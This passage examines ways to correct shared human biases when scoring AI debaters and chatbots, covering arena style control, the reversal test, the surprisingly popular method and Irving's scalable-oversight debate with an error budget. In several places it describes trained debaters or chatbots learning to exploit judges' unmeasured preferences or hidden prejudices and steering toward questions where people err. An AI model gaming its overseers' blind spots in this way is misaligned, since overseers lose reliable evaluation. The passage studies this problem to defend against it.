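The most direct method is to have people judge some items whose true values are known, measure their errors, and correct their other judgments accordingly. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, did this with jars of small objects. They asked 812 people to guess the number of objects in one of five jars, and found that a straight line described the typical guess well:

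ln(median guess) = 0.87 × ln(true number) + 0.68

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The line implies these errors for the five jars:

| Objects in the jar | Median guess on the fitted line | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 63 | +18% |
| 139 | 144 | +4% |
| 659 | 559 | −15% |
| 5,897 | 3,765 | −36% |
| 27,852 | 14,533 | −48% |

One can correct a new crowd's median by inverting the line, which means taking the median's natural logarithm, subtracting 0.68, dividing by 0.87 and converting back. A median guess of 1,000 becomes about 1,285. Kao and colleagues built a similar correction for the mean, which is usually too high because a few people guess very large numbers. A third method estimates the true number as the value most likely to have produced the whole set of guesses.

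In simulated crowds, each of the three correction methods beat each of five standard methods, including the plain mean and median, in 58–78% of trials. The simulations drew their guesses from the fitted lines, which favours the corrections. With guesses from real people, two of the three still beat all five standard methods, and the third, the corrected mean, beat three of them. About 200 guesses at known quantities were enough to learn a useful correction.

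The organizer of the rent debate could try the same thing with housing questions whose answers are now known, such as whether building fell in a particular city after it capped rents. If judges overrated arguments with a sad story by 0.20 on those questions, the organizer could subtract 0.20 from B's score, which would leave B at 0.50, behind A.

But the bias may be different on questions that nobody can check. Judges of a settled question might have building figures to go on, so a sad story might add only 0.08 to their ratings. Subtracting 0.08 from B leaves it at 0.62, still ahead of A. Bias can vary even within the jar task, where the error changes direction as the jars get fuller. Kao and colleagues refused to extend their line to jars with few enough objects to count, because they expected people to behave differently there. An organizer who applies a correction from factual questions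 to a dispute about values is extrapolating much further.

The organizer could test part of that leap by learning the correction on settled housing questions and trying it on settled questions about crime or health. If the correction failed there, it would be hard to trust on questions of values. Success would be encouraging, though the test would have covered only questions with checkable answers.

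### Features that someone can measure

When the right answers aren't known, an organizer can measure a suspect feature of each argument, such as its length, estimate how much ratings rise with it, and subtract that amount. Chatbot leaderboards do this on a large scale under the name "style control". On Arena.ai, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site has shown its style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

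The method predicts each vote from the two models' strengths and from differences in style:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in list items) + …

It uses two more features, headings and bold text, and ranks the models by strength alone. In 2024, Arena.ai published a coefficient of 0.249 for length and coefficients of about 0.02 to 0.03 for the other three features. So if the difference in length increases by one standard deviation in A's favour, A's odds of winning rise by about 28%.

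Huang and colleagues applied style control to a contest in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. NVIDIA's own chatbot, included for comparison, led the agents' best chatbot by 21 points without style control and by one point with it.

The changes can be much larger. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, also applies style control by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, report that in July 2026 style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Broader controls, including ones for vocabulary and sentence structure, moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in their analysis of about 127,000 of the site's votes.

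Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether such changes make a ranking more accurate by comparing it with tests that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.717. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and the full set of controls lowered it to 0.635. Formatting control reduced the correlation on all seven measures of ability they used, although each reduction could be due to chance. These results aren't decisive, because a capable model can give poor answers, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38. But they don't support the idea that style control removes more bias than merit.

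However, a regression's estimate of a feature's effect includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany that feature. Suppose sad stories add 0.25 to ratings through bias, but debaters mostly tell them when somebody has suffered a relevant harm, so arguments with sad stories also have 0.10 more merit on average. The regression then finds an effect of 0.35. Subtracting that from B's rating leaves 0.35, which is 0.10 less than B deserves.

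Features also overlap, so the correction for one depends on which others the researchers thought to measure. In the French data, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the model included only formatting, but 11.0% higher odds when it also included length and language.

Any unmeasured feature that sways judges still affects the score, and training rewards debaters for finding it. If the organizer penalizes length and negative words, a debater might learn to mention the dead tenant's cat. Something similar may have happened in the second round of the chatbot contest. After an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained its chatbot further on people's votes, the chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (pieces of words). Its style-controlled rating also rose, from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind. Much of that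 gain may be real, since 61 tokens is very little space to answer a hard question. But some of it could come from features of longer answers that people like and the four style measures miss.

### The same case, put differently

Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from merit requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content. In the rent debate, an editor could write a plain version of B with the same facts, and the organizer could show each version to a random half of the judges on each side. If the original averaged 0.70 and the plain version 0.58, the organizer could attribute the 0.12 difference to the storytelling without knowing whether rent caps work.

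However, the tenant dies in both versions, so if the death itself moves judges more than it should, that part of the bias remains. The editor can't remove the death without removing evidence. The experiment works best for features that are clearly not evidence, such as bold type or the order of the speakers.

One can also change the question, which was enough to remove the football bettors' bias towards favourites. For status quo bias, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a method in 2006 that they called the reversal test. It applies to anything that can go up or down. Suppose a city lets landlords raise rents by up to 3% a year, and the judges reject a proposal to lower the limit to 2%. The test then goes as follows:

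1. Ask the judges whether lowering the limit would have bad consequences overall. They say that it would.
2. Ask about a change in the opposite direction, to 4%.
3. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe 3% is better than the levels on either side of it. Ask them why.
4. If they have no good explanation, suspect status quo bias, because it would be quite a coincidence if the existing limit happened to be the best one.

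One good explanation is the cost of making a change. Suppose a 4% limit would be worth $1 million a year more to the city, but rewriting leases and retraining officials would cost $3 million. A judge who expects the new limit to last only two years is right to oppose it, and she could consistently oppose a change to 2% as well. A judge who expects it to last ten years can't give this reason, because the city would pay $3 million once and gain $10 million. Transition costs can justify keeping a rule that is slightly worse than the alternative, or one that will soon change anyway, but not a much worse rule that will last.

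The judges could also reasonably answer that the effects of any change are too uncertain, or that officials have adjusted the limit every year in response to evidence, so it isn't a coincidence that 3% works well.

Bostrom and Ord also described a double reversal test, for cases where keeping things as they are would require action. Suppose a tax on empty flats would lower rents by 10%, and the judges prefer rents as they are. Now suppose thousands of temporary workers are about to arrive and push rents up by 10%, and the judges would support the tax to keep rents steady. If the workers later leave, rents will fall 10% below today's level. If the judges would still keep the tax, they seem to approve of the lower rents after all, and have some reason to support the tax today. Transition costs matter here too, since the judges might keep the tax only because repealing it would be a nuisance.

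Both tests reveal an inconsistency but don't measure the bias. To measure it, the organizer would need to run the experiment that presents the same law to some judges as current and to others as a proposal, and also assure the judges that switching would take almost no money or effort. The reversal test also works only on things that can change in two directions. It can't be used on a cap in a city that has none, because there is nothing to reduce, or on a story about a dead tenant, because the story has no opposite.

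### What judges expect other judges to say

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because the city is large and famous, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the method correctly chooses it. In tests that included trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

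Asking judges to predict how many others will approve could in principle remove a bias that most judges share. Suppose the organizer asks whether a sad story is good evidence, and the judges know from experience that 90% of people approve of such stories when they are good evidence and 70% approve even when they aren't. The judges initially think the two cases are equally likely, and each treats her own reaction as a clue. By Bayes' rule, a judge who approves of the story expects about 81% of the others to approve, and a judge who doesn't expects 75%.

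| The story is really | Share who approve | Average prediction | Majority's verdict | Surprisingly popular verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 90% | 81% | Good | Good |
| Weak evidence | 70% | 79% | Good | Weak |

The majority approves of the story whether it is strong or weak. But when it is weak, fewer judges approve than the group had predicted, so the method gets both cases right.

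The method works because some judges respond to the quality of the evidence and everyone accurately estimates how many people a weak story persuades. If 90% of judges approved of sad stories regardless of quality, the judges would predict 90% approval and get 90%, so comparing the two would reveal nothing.

A crowd may also contain no judges who know better. In one experiment, Kao and colleagues showed people what they said was the average of others' guesses, then let them revise their own. The researchers checked whether the 231 of 602 people who ignored this information were hidden experts, but those people's guesses were no more accurate than anyone else's. The experiment didn't test the surprisingly popular method, because participants didn't predict what others would say, but it's a reason not to assume that every crowd contains people with special knowledge.

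The method could also make a concealed prejudice worse. Suppose 60% of judges privately approve of an argument that blames high rents on a minority, but most of them are ashamed of this and think few others agree. If the judges predict 40% approval on average, the argument is surprisingly popular. A debater trained on such a score would learn to appeal to whatever its judges like but don't admit to liking.

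### Judges who don't have the bias

An organizer who suspects a shared bias can add people who are unlikely to have it. To counter status quo bias in judging a rent cap, half the panel could come from a city that already has one and half from a city that doesn't. If judges in each city add 0.10 to the case for their own city's law, the bias favours opposite sides, and averaging the two halves cancels it. Recruiting from both cities turns the shared bias into a difference between groups, which a cross-group score is good at removing.

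People without a negativity bias are harder to find. AI judges may have the bias too, because many learned from human writing and ratings. *RSI Arena* reports that WildBench, a test that used an AI judge, agreed closely with human voters about which chatbots were best, with a correlation of 0.95. That makes the AI judge a good substitute for people, but less promising as a judge without their biases.

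The people a policy affects are an obvious choice for exposing a prejudice or a blind spot, though they may be biased too. Suppose left- and right-leaning residents both give a score of 0.60 to the argument that newcomers should wait ten years before the cap protects them, when it deserves 0.40. The organizer adds newcomers to the panel as a third group.

| Newcomers' rating | Average of three groups | Lowest group |
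|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no bias) | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 (0.30 too low) | 0.43 | 0.10 |

If the newcomers are unbiased, the lowest group rating is exactly right, while the average keeps two-thirds of the residents' bias. If the newcomers are protecting their own interests, the average is close to right by luck, while the lowest rating replaces an error of 0.20 with a larger one in the other direction. Using the lowest rating in effect gives the newcomers a veto, so the score's accuracy depends on their judgment.

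The ratings don't show which row of the table is true, so the organizer can't use them to choose between the average and the veto. A more cautious option is to ask both newcomers and residents for their reasons when their ratings differ widely, and to leave the score unchanged until somebody has looked into the difference.

### Assuming that groups are equal

Researchers sometimes replace missing information with an assumption about what an unbiased result would look like. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a method for ranking people from pairwise comparisons, such as which of two job candidates is better. Each candidate i has a true score sᵢ, and each judge k adds a personal bias θₖ to the score of anyone in a particular group, such as women. The judge is more likely to choose the candidate with the higher total.

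The method can detect that one judge favours women more than another does. But the comparisons can't show how much of the judges' shared preference is bias, for the same reason that ratings can't separate m from b. Adding 0.5 to every judge's bias towards women and subtracting 0.5 from every woman's true score leaves all the totals the same.

Ferrara treated law students' admission test scores, undergraduate grades and first-year law school grades as three judges. The estimated gender biases were 0.33, −0.36 and 0.07, which nearly cancel. The estimated racial biases were −1.53, −0.73 and −1.79, which do not cancel because all three favour white students. The racial estimates can be interpreted as bias in the measures only if we assume that the groups had equal ability. If unequal schooling had left some students less prepared, the scores might accurately measure the effect of that earlier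 injustice.

In *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026) explicitly assume that true scores don't depend on group membership, so any systematic difference between the groups must be bias. They call this the "We're All Equal" worldview. In simulations where this assumption was true and the bias was strong, a method that gave the two groups equal total weight produced more accurate rankings than methods that ignored group membership.

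The method worked less well on real data. Ahnert and colleagues tested it on photographs that crowdworkers had compared in pairs, choosing the older person each time. In the 6,123 photographs with usable ages, the women were younger than the men on average, so the researchers kept only equal numbers of men and women of each age, which left 4,806. The workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age, but this bias was weak, and the method overcorrected. It put too many women near the top of the ranking and was less accurate than the methods that ignored gender.

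To correct for status quo bias, a debate organizer could similarly assume that, over many questions, the case for the current law is on average no better than the case against it. If judges rated the case for the current law 0.10 higher on average, the organizer would subtract 0.10 from its ratings. But good laws probably survive longer than bad ones, so the case for the current law may deserve a higher average rating. If it deserved to be 0.04 higher, the correction would be 0.04 too large. Ahnert and colleagues could rebalance their data because they knew the people's ages, but the organizer has no record of how good each law is.

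### Letting a debater reject some of the judges' answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes the weaker assumption that people are systematically wrong on at most a small fraction ε of all the questions they might face. Nobody has to know which questions these are or which way people err on them.

The proposal relies on an idealized form of debate. A large question depends on many smaller ones, and people could in principle answer all of them and combine the results. Debate is a shortcut: the debaters choose which small questions to bring to a person. Irving explains in an online comment that a systematic human bias can spoil the full procedure, even without the shortcut. His example is research on AI safety, where people like to be optimistic about new schemes.

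In the modified debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any other. If both debaters are ideally capable, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.

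Suppose people could be asked 10,000 questions about housing and ε is 1%, so Bob can reject 100 answers. If Alice's whole case depends on judges finding one eviction story convincing, Bob rejects that answer and wins. If she has 150 separate pieces of evidence, each enough to establish her claim and each depending on a different answer, he can't reject them all. The protocol can therefore withstand an error that every judge on both sides shares, which no method of combining their ratings can do. But if sad stories distort the answers to 500 questions, Bob's 100 rejections may not be enough.

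Bob's rule would be too large to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The organizer resets Cliff after each answer, and uses a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Irving notes that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, and isn't sure how to avoid this.

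#### How large should ε be?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but for many important questions there are no correct answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving said that in some cases, a team with more expertise and more time can produce more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

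The first answer works for mistakes that effort can fix. If experts with a month to think are as attached to the status quo as ordinary judges, the two sets of answers will agree, and the estimate of ε will be too low. The second shows how much protection the developers can add while keeping the system useful, which may be more or less than they need. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the system stops being useful when protected against errors on 2%, the developers still have to choose between a useful system and a safe one.

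Dai also worried that ε might give Bob too much power. The answers that bear on one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could reject them all, and Alice would lose even if she was right. Irving's reply didn't address this.

#### Which questions count?

The size of ε also depends on which questions are used to measure it. Irving contrasts the questions people normally receive with those that come up in debates between trained debaters, which could be very different. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions but on half the questions in a debate, if the debaters have learned to steer towards that 1%.

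If ε refers to ordinary questions, Bob can reject all of those mistakes. But the questions in debates might be so unusual that nearly all of them fall within the same 1%, and then he can also reject almost every good answer. If ε refers to the questions in debates, the organizer can at least observe them, but must assume that people are rarely wrong on the questions that debaters choose to ask them after long training to win votes.
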